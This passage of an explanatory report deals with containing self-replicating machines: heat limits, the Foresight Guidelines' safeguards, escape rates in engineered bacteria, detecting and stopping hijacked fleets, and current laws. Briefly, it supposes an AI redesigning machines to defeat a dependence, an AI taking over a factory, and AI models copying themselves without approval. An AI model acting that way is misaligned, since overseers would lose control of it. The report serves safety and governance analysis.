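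Freitas's figure of 20 months is less firm than his others. It matches the time his model gives for the last doubling alone. With heat output capped, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the earlier doublings together would take about as long as the last. The calculation also appears to count too much heat. It multiplies the 100 megajoules by the mass of the whole biosphere, but by his own figures only 23 per cent of that mass would become replicators, and only half of those would be made in the last doubling. Including the earlier doublings and correcting the heat would give a total of between four and five months.

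More efficient replicators could weaken the limit much further. Freitas reports Drexler's claim that molecular manufacturing might in theory release as little as 0.1 megajoules of heat per kilogram, a thousandth of what Freitas assumed. In Freitas's model, the last doubling could then take 14 hours without exceeding 4°C. He also mentions Ralph Merkle's conjecture that some processes could release almost no heat. Freitas answers that nobody has a design that comes close, and that after billions of years of evolution, plants and other living things use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. That makes a very efficient replicator unlikely in the near term, though not impossible.

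Very slow replicators would produce little heat, but to deplete the biosphere they would have to consume it faster than it regrows. Freitas estimates that this would require consuming between 0.4 and 10 per cent of it each year.

Waste heat would also limit machines of ordinary size. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) argues that waste heat limits the size of the world economy even after carbon emissions stop. People now use about 20 terawatts, and nine doublings would bring that to about 10,000 terawatts, the figure in Freitas's model. If the first doubling took four years, the second two and the rest one year each, energy use would reach that level in 13 years.

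Solar power would raise this limit, since panels mostly redirect energy that would have warmed the ground anyway. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion humanoids, if each used as little power as a human body. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings of the humanoid population that existed in 2025. A population of machines could crowd people out long before it reached either limit.

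## Which design constraints would keep replication contained?

Heat and sunlight would limit a population of machines only after it had become enormous. Designers could set a much lower limit by building machines that can copy themselves only while people supply an essential input, such as instructions, a part or a fuel. The best-known list of such safeguards is the Foresight Guidelines, which the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing drew up during and after a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California. Drexler and Merkle took part.

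The Guidelines are about molecular machines, which nobody can yet build, but most of the ideas apply to robots too. The central rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Version 3.7, from June 2000, recommends making replicators depend on outside instructions or artificial materials, encrypting their blueprints, building in end dates and recording every copy. It also suggests running control signals through the whole device, so that a piece that breaks off can't work alone.

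Compliance with the Guidelines was voluntary. The drafters modelled them on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on genetic engineering, under which privately funded laboratories kept submitting their plans for review although they didn't have to. But the NIH could withhold grants from institutions that ignored its rules, and the Foresight Institute had no such power. Freitas and Merkle report that the nanotechnology company Zyvex became the first corporate supporter in June 2000. Both of them worked there and had helped to draft the Guidelines, so the endorsement was not independent. Zyvex's chief executive, James Von Ehr, wanted funding agencies to require a pledge of adherence, while Dyson thought the Guidelines "a bit too cautious". No government appears to have made them binding.

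A later draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), turned the rules into scorecards on which developers, companies and governments rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein admits that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult".

### Instructions from outside

In a broadcast architecture, machines must receive the instructions for copying themselves from an outside transmitter, whereas in von Neumann's design every machine carries a full description of itself. As Freitas and Merkle explain, one central computer keeps the plans and sends each step to many simple constructors, which carry it out as they receive it. Similarly, the nucleus of a living cell sends out RNA messages, and up to ten million ribosomes build proteins from them without storing the plans. NASA's 1980 participants had also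 considered a lunar factory that got its replication instructions from Earth.

The broadcast architecture removes information closure, because the machines depend on a transmitter for their copying instructions. If people switch off the transmitter, copying stops even when the machines have plenty of metal and sunlight, and nobody has to find them first. At the desert mine, the bankruptcy might then have stopped the fleet from growing, because no staff would have been left to run the transmitter. But an automatic transmitter on solar power would have kept the fleet growing.

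A machine could defeat the safeguard by recording the broadcast. A microscopic constructor might have no room to store the plans, but an ordinary robot can hold a terabyte on a memory card. Encrypting the broadcast keeps outsiders from reading it, but the robot still has to decode each instruction to follow it, and it could save the result. Designers would need robots that can't save what they receive, which is difficult when most robots contain a general-purpose computer. The transmitter is also a weak point, because an intruder who took it over would control every constructor at once.

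Owners would have reasons to make the robots less dependent on transmitted instructions. Building on uneven ground takes constant small corrections, and a radio signal needs about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back. Each decision that designers move from the transmitter to the robot speeds up the work, but if they move enough of them, the robot will carry most of the plan on board.

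### A part or fuel that people control

The Guidelines also recommend "absolute dependence" on a single artificial fuel, or on artificial vitamins that don't exist in any natural environment. Withholding fuel is the stronger measure because it stops a machine from both copying itself and working, while a machine without its vitamins can't finish a copy but can carry on working.

Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, apply the idea to a self-copying machine that Alex Ellery's group at Carleton University in Canada is developing for the Moon. The machine would get nearly all its materials from lunar rock, but sodium and chlorine are scarce there, so people would ship salt from Earth. Without it, the machines could not make silicone plastics, clear glass or some of their magnets, and they could not renew the chemicals they use to extract metals. As a second control, Ellery and Eiben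 propose that tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium come from a central mine on the Moon, in a deposit left by asteroids. The machines need these elements for motors, cutting tools and the vacuum tubes they would use instead of chips.

Ellery and Eiben point out that withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars. It wouldn't work near an ocean on Earth either. A vitamin, which is something the machine needs but can't make, has to be scarce wherever the machine might go. Computer chips are the vitamin for robots on Earth today, although nobody chose them as a safeguard. That protection will weaken if companies automate chip plants, because robots will be able to make more of their own parts without anyone having decided to remove a control.

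Stockpiles also make cutting off the supply less effective, because the fleet can keep growing until the stocks run out. Small stocks are safer but less convenient, and Ellery and Eiben expect central supply points to become traffic bottlenecks as the fleet grows. An owner would then want more depots and bigger reserves, which both make the supply harder to cut off.

### Escape in engineered bacteria

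Biologists have tested this kind of dependence in living replicators. In 2015, groups led by George Church at Harvard and Farren Isaacs at Yale reported strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that needed a synthetic amino acid, a protein building block that the bacteria could not make or find in nature. Bacteria that depend on an ordinary nutrient may get it from soil or other organisms. The two groups therefore altered several essential genes so that the cells needed the synthetic amino acid to make working proteins from them.

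The escape frequency is the probability, per copy made, that a replicator loses the dependence meant to contain it. Biologists estimate it by spreading a huge number of cells on plates without the nutrient they depend on and counting the colonies that grow. This gives the share of cells that have escaped, which is close enough to the probability per copy for a rough comparison. The Harvard and Yale groups found no colonies with their best strains. The Harvard test could have detected as few as about 2 escapes per 10¹² cells, and the Yale test about 5. The NIH recommends a limit of 1 in 10⁸.

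If a test of N cells finds no escapes, it shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the escape frequency is below about 3/N, not that it is zero. Strains with a single altered gene did much worse, because a single mutation can undo the change. Older safeguards of that type often failed in roughly one cell in a million.

The expected number of escapes is

copies made × escape frequency

| Copies made | At 1 in a million | At 1 in 10⁸ | At 1 in 10¹² |
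|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| One billion | 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| One trillion | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

At an escape frequency of 1 in 10¹², a billion copies have about a one in a thousand chance of producing even one escape. At 1 in a million, they produce an expected 1,000 escapes. One may be enough to defeat containment, since an escaped replicator can multiply without the nutrient. A single replicator needs only 30 doublings to become a billion and ten more to become a trillion, at which point even the best frequency in the table gives one expected escape.

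Much of this applies to machines too. A bigger fleet has more chances to go wrong, and several dependences protect better than one, as long as no single change removes them all. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in a million copies would fail together once in 10¹² copies.

The comparison with bacteria is limited because they lose their dependence through random mutation, whereas machines need not mutate at all. But people could redesign a machine, and so could a sufficiently capable AI. An engineer trying to remove the need for lunar salt could look for substitutes, change several parts of the design together and send the new version to the whole fleet overnight. The risk would then depend on how many people or AI systems were trying and how hard the problem was, and very little on the number of copies. If someone had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding each year, the chance over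 ten years would be nearly 10 per cent, whether the fleet had made a thousand copies or a billion. The experiments are good evidence that designers can build a dependence that resists accidental loss, but not that it would resist deliberate redesign.

### Making copying errors fatal

If the blueprint is an unencrypted file, one wrong digit might make a robot's arm slightly longer. The robot might still work and pass the change to its offspring, which is how von Neumann's machines could have evolved. The Guidelines therefore recommend encrypting the blueprint so that robots can copy themselves but not evolve. Any copying error will then "randomize" the blueprint, and the offspring that receives it would be unable to build anything.

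With some common ciphers, changing one digit of the encrypted file changes only one digit of the decoded file, so designers would have to choose a cipher that spreads each error through the whole blueprint. Encryption also protects only the stored file. Errors can still occur after the machine decodes its blueprint, and a worn tool can make every part slightly too large. The machine also needs a key to read its blueprint, and anyone who obtained that key could change the design and encrypt it again.

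Ellery and Eiben would correct errors instead. Their machine would carry several copies of its blueprint, perhaps five, and go by the majority wherever they differed. It would also use check digits like those in spacecraft communications, where engineers routinely get errors down to one bit in 10⁹. For the blueprint, they consider one in 10¹⁵ desirable. Suppose the blueprint has 10 billion bits, a little over a gigabyte. The chance of an error in one copy would be about

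10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10⁻⁵

or 1 in 100,000, so a fleet that made a million copies would include about ten with an error. At one bit in 10⁹, every copy would have about ten errors. Designers could use both methods, so that correction made errors rare and encryption made the remaining ones fatal.

Ellery and Eiben also want machines that can't learn while operating and that can receive messages but not send them to one another. Blocking messages between machines would remove the mesh network, so they could no longer use it to share computing power or spread new behaviour through the fleet. But if this also prevented machines from reporting to their owner, a machine that shut down could not confirm that it had done so. The owner had the same problem with the sixty machines behind the hill.

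### End dates and generation limits

A built-in end date stops a machine from running indefinitely, but the population can still grow if each copy gets a later date. At 0.69 copies a year, the rate that doubles a population annually, a machine that works for two years makes about 1.4 copies before it stops, so the population still grows. It would shrink only if the working life were less than about 17 months. To end the whole line, every copy would have to inherit its parent's end date.

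A shared shutdown date would stop all of an owner's useful machines at once. The owner would probably want a way to extend the date, and an intruder could use the same mechanism. A faulty or altered clock could also keep a machine running past the date.

Counting generations avoids the need for a clock. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, borrows the method from human cells. The ends of a cell's chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter each time it divides, and after roughly 50 divisions most cells stop dividing. Ellery's machine would have a tail of blank memory cells attached to its blueprint:

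1. Before each round of copying, the machine physically removes one cell from its tail.
2. It builds the offspring's memory with a tail of the same, shortened length.
3. It copies the blueprint into that memory.
4. When a machine has no tail left, it can't make any more copies.

Ellery prefers removing a real component to lowering a number in software, because a component is harder to restore by mistake. If each machine makes r offspring per generation, the population after i generations is

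P = (1 + r)ⁱ

If each machine makes two copies per generation and copying stops after 13 generations, one machine becomes 3¹³, or about 1.6 million. The limit has to be exact because each extra generation triples the population. A tail of 20 cells instead of 13 would allow 20 generations and about 3.5 billion machines.

The weak point is the counting mechanism. A machine that makes two offspring with tails of equal length needs a second counter to track them. Ellery compares a failure of this counter to cancer, in which cells rebuild their telomeres and divide without limit. If the mechanism failed once in a million copies, and the failure passed to the offspring, a fleet of 1.6 million would probably contain at least one machine that could replicate without limit. As a backup, Ellery suggests a stored computer virus that would disable the machine's control circuits if the machine began a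 third offspring in one generation. The virus would help only if the fault that broke the counter had not also disabled the virus.

### Records of every copy

The Guidelines call for "audit trails" and for designs that make any replicating system traceable. A record could list each machine's serial number, its parent, when and where it was built, and the parts used. Records don't prevent copying, but they rule out undetected copying, which would otherwise let a small fault grow for years.

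A faulty or hijacked machine can keep false records, so people need an independent count to check them against. Deliveries of vitamin parts, which the machines cannot make themselves, provide one. If a supplier has delivered 500 sets of chips, and the records show 470 new machines and 10 unused sets, 20 sets are missing. Some may have broken, or they may all be in machines that nobody has listed. The check works only if someone carries it out and the parts still come only from outside.

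### One factory with an off switch

Researchers in evolutionary robotics, who breed robot designs much as farmers breed animals, have proposed a more direct constraint. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, warn that the adaptability and randomness of evolving robots "severely weaken human control". In Eiben's EvoSphere concept, described by Ellery and Eiben, robots would combine their designs in software, but only one central facility, a "birth clinic", could build the bodies. New robots would learn to control their bodies in a nursery, and only those that worked as intended could reproduce. Operators could shut down the clinic if they disliked the results.

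If robots can be made only in a facility and cannot build others themselves, their numbers can rise only as fast as the facility produces them. A plant that makes 1,000 robots a month will have made 120,000 after ten years, whereas 1,000 self-replicating robots that doubled in number every year would reach about a million in the same time. Shutting down the facility would stop production, but robots that had already left would keep operating, so a dangerous fleet could still do harm.

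Ellery and Eiben call central production their "most aggressive" option and reject it as impractical for the Moon because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication. It is already normal on Earth, where UBTECH, XPeng and 1X build their humanoids in factories that people can shut down. The safeguard would fail if robots could build and equip another factory, or if the plant's operators lost control of it to an intruder or to the AI running it. It would also weaken as companies opened more plants, because people would have to shut down all of them.

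Jacobstein argues for combining many safeguards. He cites Freitas and Merkle's list of 137 ways in which replicator designs can differ, and treats each one as a possible place for a control. Safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. For example, a machine could require broadcast instructions and an artificial fuel, and also have a shared end date. If it stored the end date and its rule against recording broadcasts in the same computer, one software update could remove two of these three safeguards. Ellery and Eiben warn that partial control over learning and evolution is more dangerous than none, because "it offers an illusion of control".

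### Safer practices for swarms

Limits on copying don't make the robots' work safe. A swarm of machines that can't reproduce may still block a road or drop something on a house, even if no individual robot is faulty. In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) propose checks on swarms at every stage from the first idea to recycling. They knew of no commercial swarms in use when they wrote, so they drew on research systems and imagined cases.

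Winfield and colleagues' main tool is an ethical risk assessment, which extends an ordinary safety assessment to harms such as loss of privacy or lack of consent. Engineers carry it out with people the swarm would affect, first on the written requirements and again after testing. It builds on ten questions from earlier work by Hunt and Hauert, which consider the individual robot and the swarm separately. For example, an assessor asks whether one robot could injure someone, and then whether the joint behaviour of many could. The assessor also asks whether users can intervene to prevent unwanted behaviour and whether anyone can analyse a failure afterwards.

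In one worked example, 30 large drones patrol California around the clock for three months to find and put out forest fires. Each can fly 1,000 kilometres, and a small human team oversees them. The table lists some of the risks.

| Risk | Estimated likelihood | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Drones collide, crash or drop their load in the wrong place | Medium | Test each aircraft, give the swarm a safe fallback such as circling, and record flight data |
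| Drones put out a fire that someone lit on purpose | High | Require human approval before they attack a fire |
| Someone uses the swarm for war or other purposes | High | Carry out a separate assessment for each new use |
| People trust the system too much | Medium | Test it thoroughly and use it to assist firefighters |
| Drones film people on the ground | Medium | Process images on board, send only those of fires and delete the rest |

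The second risk includes controlled burns and barbecues, where the drones would be doing what their designers intended. Requiring human approval deals with this risk but adds some delay. The same requirement would greatly slow a replicating fleet. If one person had to approve every copy and could check 50 a day, the fleet could add at most 50 machines a day, whatever its size.

A drone that cannot determine what to do next can reasonably circle until its fuel runs low, but a safe fallback for a machine that can build others would have to include stopping construction. None of the four worked cases involves self-replicating robots, so an assessment team would have to add the question of whether the fallback stops construction.

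Winfield and colleagues also propose a governance board for each swarm, with an independent chair and members from the affected groups. The board would have direct access to the swarm's data and could order changes to its operation. It would supervise the swarm closely at first and more lightly once surprises became rare. After a serious accident, it would appoint independent investigators and return to close supervision. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the risk assessment is subjective and may miss risks. Its value depends on who takes part and how willing they are to imagine failures in a project they want to succeed.

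### Who would accept the constraints?

A designer who wants a replicator to spread will not give it an end date. The Guidelines argue that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it, but the same objection applies to the Guidelines' own voluntary rules. Jacobstein accepts that a determined and sophisticated group could, with considerable difficulty, turn a contained system into one that replicates in the wild.

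The Guidelines suggest insurance discounts for developers who certify that they follow the rules, and restricted access to advanced technology and markets for those who refuse. These incentives could influence a company that needs insurance and customers, but they would have less effect on an army or a terrorist group.

The 99.99 per cent argument is much stronger for microscopic replicators than for a robot industry, at least until such an industry can supply itself. Jacobstein notes that controls on nuclear weapons have partly worked because the raw materials are hard to get, whereas molecular machines could be made mostly of carbon, which is everywhere. Robots of ordinary size are closer to the nuclear case, because the one developer in ten thousand who ignored the rules would still need mines, precision gearboxes and a chip plant, and most of those would belong to people who followed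 the rules.

The main reply to the objection is that honest developers would lose little by accepting the constraints, because useful products don't need to replicate. Freitas and Merkle suggest keeping replication inside a controlled factory, which would make simpler and tougher products for use outside. A medical device that works in the bloodstream, for example, doesn't need equipment to copy itself, and leaving it out makes the device smaller and easier to design. Jacobstein adds Drexler's point that the factory doesn't need self-contained replicators either. The Foresight Institute says a machine taken out of its assembly line would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

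The reply, like Drexler's argument about incentives, is convincing for most robots on sale. It is weaker for a lunar factory or a self-expanding mine, because a rule against replication outside a contained site would defeat their purpose.

Containing the factory also doesn't make its products safe. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* calls self-replication a poor criterion for judging whether a machine could run away or be hijacked. Jacobstein thinks the primary risk is what such factories make, which could include large numbers of cheap weapons. A factory that can build almost anything could also build the equipment for a second factory, even if nobody classed the first as a replicator.

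## How would uncontrolled spread be detected and stopped, and what do current rules require?

Nobody appears to run a system for detecting a factory that has begun to equip another one without permission. Satellite operators, power companies, parts suppliers, radio regulators and robot makers could each see part of the spread, but they collect their data for other reasons.

### Signals that someone could notice

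Freitas proposed continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface from geostationary satellites. The satellites would keep an inventory of living matter and look for fast-growing hot spots, since microscopic replicators eating the biosphere would give off a lot of heat. He suggested extending the satellite systems that already monitor climate and land use. Slow replicators would stay cool, so he also recommended sampling soil, air and seawater for them.

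Some replicators might grow unseen on the seabed, using carbon from methane deposits, and come ashore later. Freitas calculated that they would warm the bottom 100 metres of water by 1°C once their total mass reached about 20,000 tonnes, when they had used less than a billionth of the ocean's non-living carbon. This estimate is too optimistic because he assumed still water, in which a heat flow of only 0.005 watts per square metre builds up a warm layer. By his own figures, the Earth's interior releases about ten times as much heat, which would warm still water by 10°C over the same depth. The deep sea is cooler than that because moving water carries the heat away, as it would the replicators' heat.

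Heat is also a poor signal for robots of ordinary size. Ten solar-powered machines per square kilometre, each using 600 watts, would release 0.006 watts per square metre, while the midday sun delivers up to about 1,000. Satellites would be more likely to detect the machines' furnaces, since instruments designed to detect forest fires already pick up steelworks and gas flares. Ordinary satellite photographs could show pits, tracks and solar panels spreading from week to week.

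A power company might notice an unexplained load from machines copying themselves. If each copy takes 1,670 kilowatt-hours, as in the earlier example of a 60-kilogram machine, making 100 copies a day takes about 7 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes use. But making one copy a day takes only 70 kilowatts, which nobody would notice at a car factory that already draws 50 megawatts. The power company also wouldn't see the load from a fleet that runs on its own solar panels.

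Suppliers could watch for unusual orders of scarce components. The gearboxes for 10,000 humanoids would be about 2 per cent of the world's yearly output, so makers would notice an order of that size from an unknown buyer. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA already check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences, and makers of gearboxes or chips could set up similar checks. These would work less well on established robot manufacturers, because their orders would look the same whether the robots were going to customers or to a fleet that nobody controls.

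Radio traffic is hard to hide completely. Encryption hides a message's contents but not the transmission itself, and devices in a mesh network transmit regularly, so receivers that measure a signal's direction could locate them. A new cluster of transmitters would stand out in a desert but not in a city full of phones and routers, and signals with a range of 100 metres are hard to pick up from far away.

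These signals would reveal little about a worm, because it doesn't need to order parts or build factories. The best evidence would be the maker's fleet data showing robots that run unknown software, move at odd hours, drain their batteries unusually fast or stop reporting at the same time. An intruder could falsify this data. Owners who keep their robots off the internet for safety, as a researcher advised after the Unitree flaws, may also prevent the maker from monitoring them.

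False alarms would use up some of the time available to stop a worm. Suppose a maker monitors 100,000 robots, and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand each day, so staff are used to about 100 false alarms a day. A worm then gets into one robot, and each infected robot infects one other per hour on average. After about five hours, 100 robots are infected. Even if the software flags them all, staff might think it had just made more errors than usual. After seven hours, 1,000 are infected, too many to mistake for routine errors. Staff who waited until then would have between four and five hours to act before the worm reached half the fleet.

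### The cost of late detection

For a population that doubles at a steady rate,

machines when found = machines at the start × 2^(time before detection / doubling time)

If 125 machines double in number every year and nobody notices for three years, there will be 1,000 to stop. After four years there will be 2,000, and after five years 4,000.

The work of removing self-replicating machines grows even faster than their number, because they keep copying themselves during the removal. Fourteen crews that each disable one machine a day would remove about 5,000 a year. If the machines double every year, they add about 0.69 copies per machine per year, so the crews can reduce the population only if it is below about 7,200 (5,000 / 0.69).

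| Years before detection | Machines when found | Time to remove them all | Total machines removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | About 2.6 months | About 1,080 |
| 4 | 2,000 | About 5.6 months | About 2,340 |
| 5 | 4,000 | About 14 months | About 5,830 |
| 6 | 8,000 | Never, with the same crews | No limit |

The times are optimistic, since the last few machines would be the hardest to find.

### Stopping robots that someone has taken over

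Hijacked robots still have owners, makers and chargers, so people have several ways to stop them. If an intruder has stolen a signing key, the maker can revoke it so that the robots reject any command signed with it. The maker can also send an update that removes the intruder's software and repairs the flaw. Both measures work only if the robots have a working connection and still accept the maker's messages.

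Some malware has a built-in command that can shut it down. In January 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI had removed a malicious program called PlugX from about 4,200 computers by sending it its built-in self-delete command. The FBI needed court warrants, even though it was acting to help the computers' owners. A robot maker or police force that needed similar permission during a fast outbreak might lose hours.

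A hasty update can itself cause damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Companies usually reduce this risk by sending an update to a few machines first, but a worm keeps spreading while they wait for the results. A robot that restarts for an update while carrying a heavy load might also drop it.

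Isolating the network can keep an intruder from sending new orders. Starting in early 2009, a group of companies and researchers blocked internet addresses that the Conficker worm used to get instructions, but the worm remained on many computers for years. Isolation also won't stop a robot worm that spreads by Bluetooth, and it can block the manufacturer's update. If there is time, it makes sense to send the update before closing the connection, or to leave one protected channel open.

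Cutting off charging is slower than a stop command but doesn't depend on the robot's software. Most humanoids work for only a few hours on a charge, so a warehouse owner could keep people away until the batteries were empty, then clean each robot's software before recharging.

### Stopping machines that build their own copies

A fleet that builds its own machines may have replaced the maker's software, changed its keys and installed solar panels. If it still needs parts it cannot make, such as chips, people can withhold them, but the fleet can keep growing until its stocks run out. At 20 new machines a month, 200 sets of chips would last ten months. Withholding parts from hijacked robots would have little effect until they needed repairs.

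Jamming fills the radio frequencies that machines use with noise. It could split a fleet into small groups and disable machines that need remote instructions, but machines that plan for themselves could carry on. Radio jamming also doesn't affect drones controlled through a long optical fibre, which both sides fly in Ukraine. Jamming would block a stop command sent by the owner. It would also block other people's communications, which is one reason US law bans private use of jammers.

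Physical removal works against both kinds of fleet, though it is dangerous near heavy or armed machines. Crews have to take the wrecks away, because other machines could reuse the parts. They also have to find every machine that can copy itself. Britain had a similar problem with the coypu, a large South American rodent that had escaped from fur farms and was damaging wetlands in eastern England. A campaign in the 1960s greatly reduced the population, but it recovered. A second campaign with 24 trappers began in 1981 and removed the last animals by 1989. The government promised the trappers a bonus for finishing within ten years, because success would put them out of work.

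For microscopic replicators, Freitas recommended research on countermeasures: simulated attacks, monitoring that could trigger a fast response, and ways for defensive machines to distinguish friends from enemies. By his rule for sizing the defence, if a defender needs 10 seconds to disable a replicator that takes 100 seconds to copy itself, a defensive force with a tenth of the replicators' mass can hold their numbers steady.

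He thought the defenders would have three advantages. They could stockpile their machines in advance, these machines wouldn't have to put effort into copying themselves, and breaking a complex machine generally takes less work than building one. He warned that if the replicators stopped copying themselves and started destroying things, only the stockpile would remain a full advantage. This is a reason to attack the replicators before they switch.

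One of Freitas's designs is a defence against replicators floating in the air. People would release 88 kilograms of tiny, non-replicating machines at each of a million sites. The machines would spread a net of very fine fibres and filter the whole atmosphere in about a day. Freitas also considered how to inspect birds and insects that had breathed in the replicators. By his calculation, the defence need not be enormous, but the machines it relies on are hypothetical, as are the replicators.

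The table compares the measures for robots and other machines of ordinary size.

| Measure | Robots that someone has taken over | Machines that build their own copies |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking keys and sending updates | Works if they are online and the intruder hasn't blocked it | Works only if the copies still use the maker's keys and software |
| Isolating networks | Blocks remote control, but not a worm that spreads by local radio | Has little effect if they plan for themselves |
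| Cutting power or charging | Usually works within hours | Works if they depend on the grid |
| Withholding components | Prevents repairs, eventually | Stops growth once stocks run out, unless they make every part |
| Jamming | Blocks the intruder's orders and the owner's | Disrupts coordination, but may not stop the work |
| Physical removal | Works, and no one builds replacements | Works if it is faster than copying |

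### Laws on machines and their software

Freitas also called for an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that could forage on their own. He exempted software simulations and purely biological experiments. No government appears to have adopted the moratorium, and no binding rule in force in December 2026 appears to name self-replicating machines. The laws that would apply to them mostly regulate the safety of each product, not the number of machines.

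The European Union's Machinery Regulation comes closest to dealing with the desert mine. It will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a 2006 directive on the same day, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. The consolidated text from the European Union (2026) contains several requirements that bear on a runaway fleet:

- A machine that can change its own behaviour must not act outside its defined task and area, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
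- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks where the risks call for it, and machines must record changes to their software.
- Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard, or prevent a machine from stopping after it has received a stop command.
- When machines work together, the stop controls must be able to stop related equipment too if it would be dangerous to leave it running.
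- Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, have a remote supervisory function, and they must not be able to operate when it is inactive.

The last requirement might have stopped the desert fleet soon after the company went bankrupt. But the Regulation defines supervision as "non permanent surveillance" through a device, so a person doesn't have to watch continuously. If a solar-powered server had kept the supervisory function active after the staff left, the machines could have continued. The supervisor may use the remote stop only when able to see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, so it would be of little use against a machine that had gone behind a hill and out of camera range.

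A company whose machines copied themselves for its own use would probably count as the manufacturer of every copy, so each one would have to meet the safety requirements. Those requirements do not limit the number of copies. They provide for records, including five years of data on safety software versions and changes, but authorities may request these only to check that a machine complies with the rules. The records could help to explain a problem afterwards, but they would not alert anyone as it happened. The Regulation does not cover weapons.

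The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, requires the European Commission to add more detailed rules for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These rules must reflect the EU AI Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, record-keeping and cybersecurity, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to other devices or networks, including most robots. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This could help authorities recognise a worm before it spreads widely. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws and must provide security updates, normally for at least five years. A company could then no longer lawfully take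 years to fix a serious flaw in a robot it sold in the EU. The Act excludes products developed solely for defence or national security.

### Drones and autonomous weapons

Most registered drones in the United States must broadcast an identifying number, their position and altitude, and the location of the operator or take-off point while they fly. This requirement has applied since September 2023, although enforcement began only in March 2024. The EU has had similar rules since January 2024, with exceptions for the lightest drones.

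Remote identification could help police find the operator of a stray drone or notice an unexpected swarm. But receivers have to be fairly close, and a hijacker could switch off the signal or broadcast a false one. Military drones are generally exempt from the requirement to broadcast, and ground robots appear to have no comparable requirement.

United Nations talks on autonomous weapons concern what machines may attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that such weapons, once activated, select and engage targets without human intervention. This excludes remotely piloted drones if a person chooses the targets, and unarmed machines that copy themselves. An armed swarm like those Turchin describes could count even if ordinary factories built every drone.

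The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that countries agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on such rules. The treaty's 128 parties make decisions by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

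Most countries wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" an agreement instead. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will recommend whether it should be binding.

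Existing humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would also ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons might cover an armed machine that changed its own design as it made copies, but it would not cover unarmed replicators.

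### Rules and promises on self-replicating AI

Governments have been more explicit about AI models that copy themselves. The introductory recitals of the EU AI Act list models copying themselves among the risks that developers should consider. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties. Article 55, which is binding, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft. It has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break it. The Act doesn't ban self-replication, and it excludes AI systems used only for military purposes.

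A voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance names loss of control as one of four risks they must assess. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Both could apply to a model that copied itself without permission, but this Californian requirement would apply only if the copying killed or injured someone.

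At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union issued a statement about severe risks from AI. The sources of risk it named include systems that replicate and adapt without explicit human approval. The signatories said they would work with companies and others to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe. The statement is not binding, and China did not sign it.

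Sixteen AI companies made a separate set of voluntary commitments at the same summit. Each promised to define levels of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies choose these levels themselves. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, for example, listed autonomous replication as a research area, which carried weaker obligations than its main categories, such as biological and cyber risks.

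The table shows what each rule or commitment covers, as of December 2026.

| Rule or commitment | Status | Physical replication | Software spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Not as such; each copy must be safe | Partly, through protection against tampering |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply now; main duties from 11 December 2027 | No | Yes, through secure design, updates and reporting |
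| Remote identification of drones | Binding in the US and EU | No | No |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No new agreement; work continues to 2028 | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding for the most capable general-purpose models | No | Yes, for models that copy themselves |
| California's law on advanced AI | Binding | No | Only if a loss of control causes harm |
| Seoul statement by governments | Voluntary | No | Yes, for AI that replicates without approval |
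| Seoul commitments by companies | Voluntary | No | Only if a company includes it in its own thresholds |
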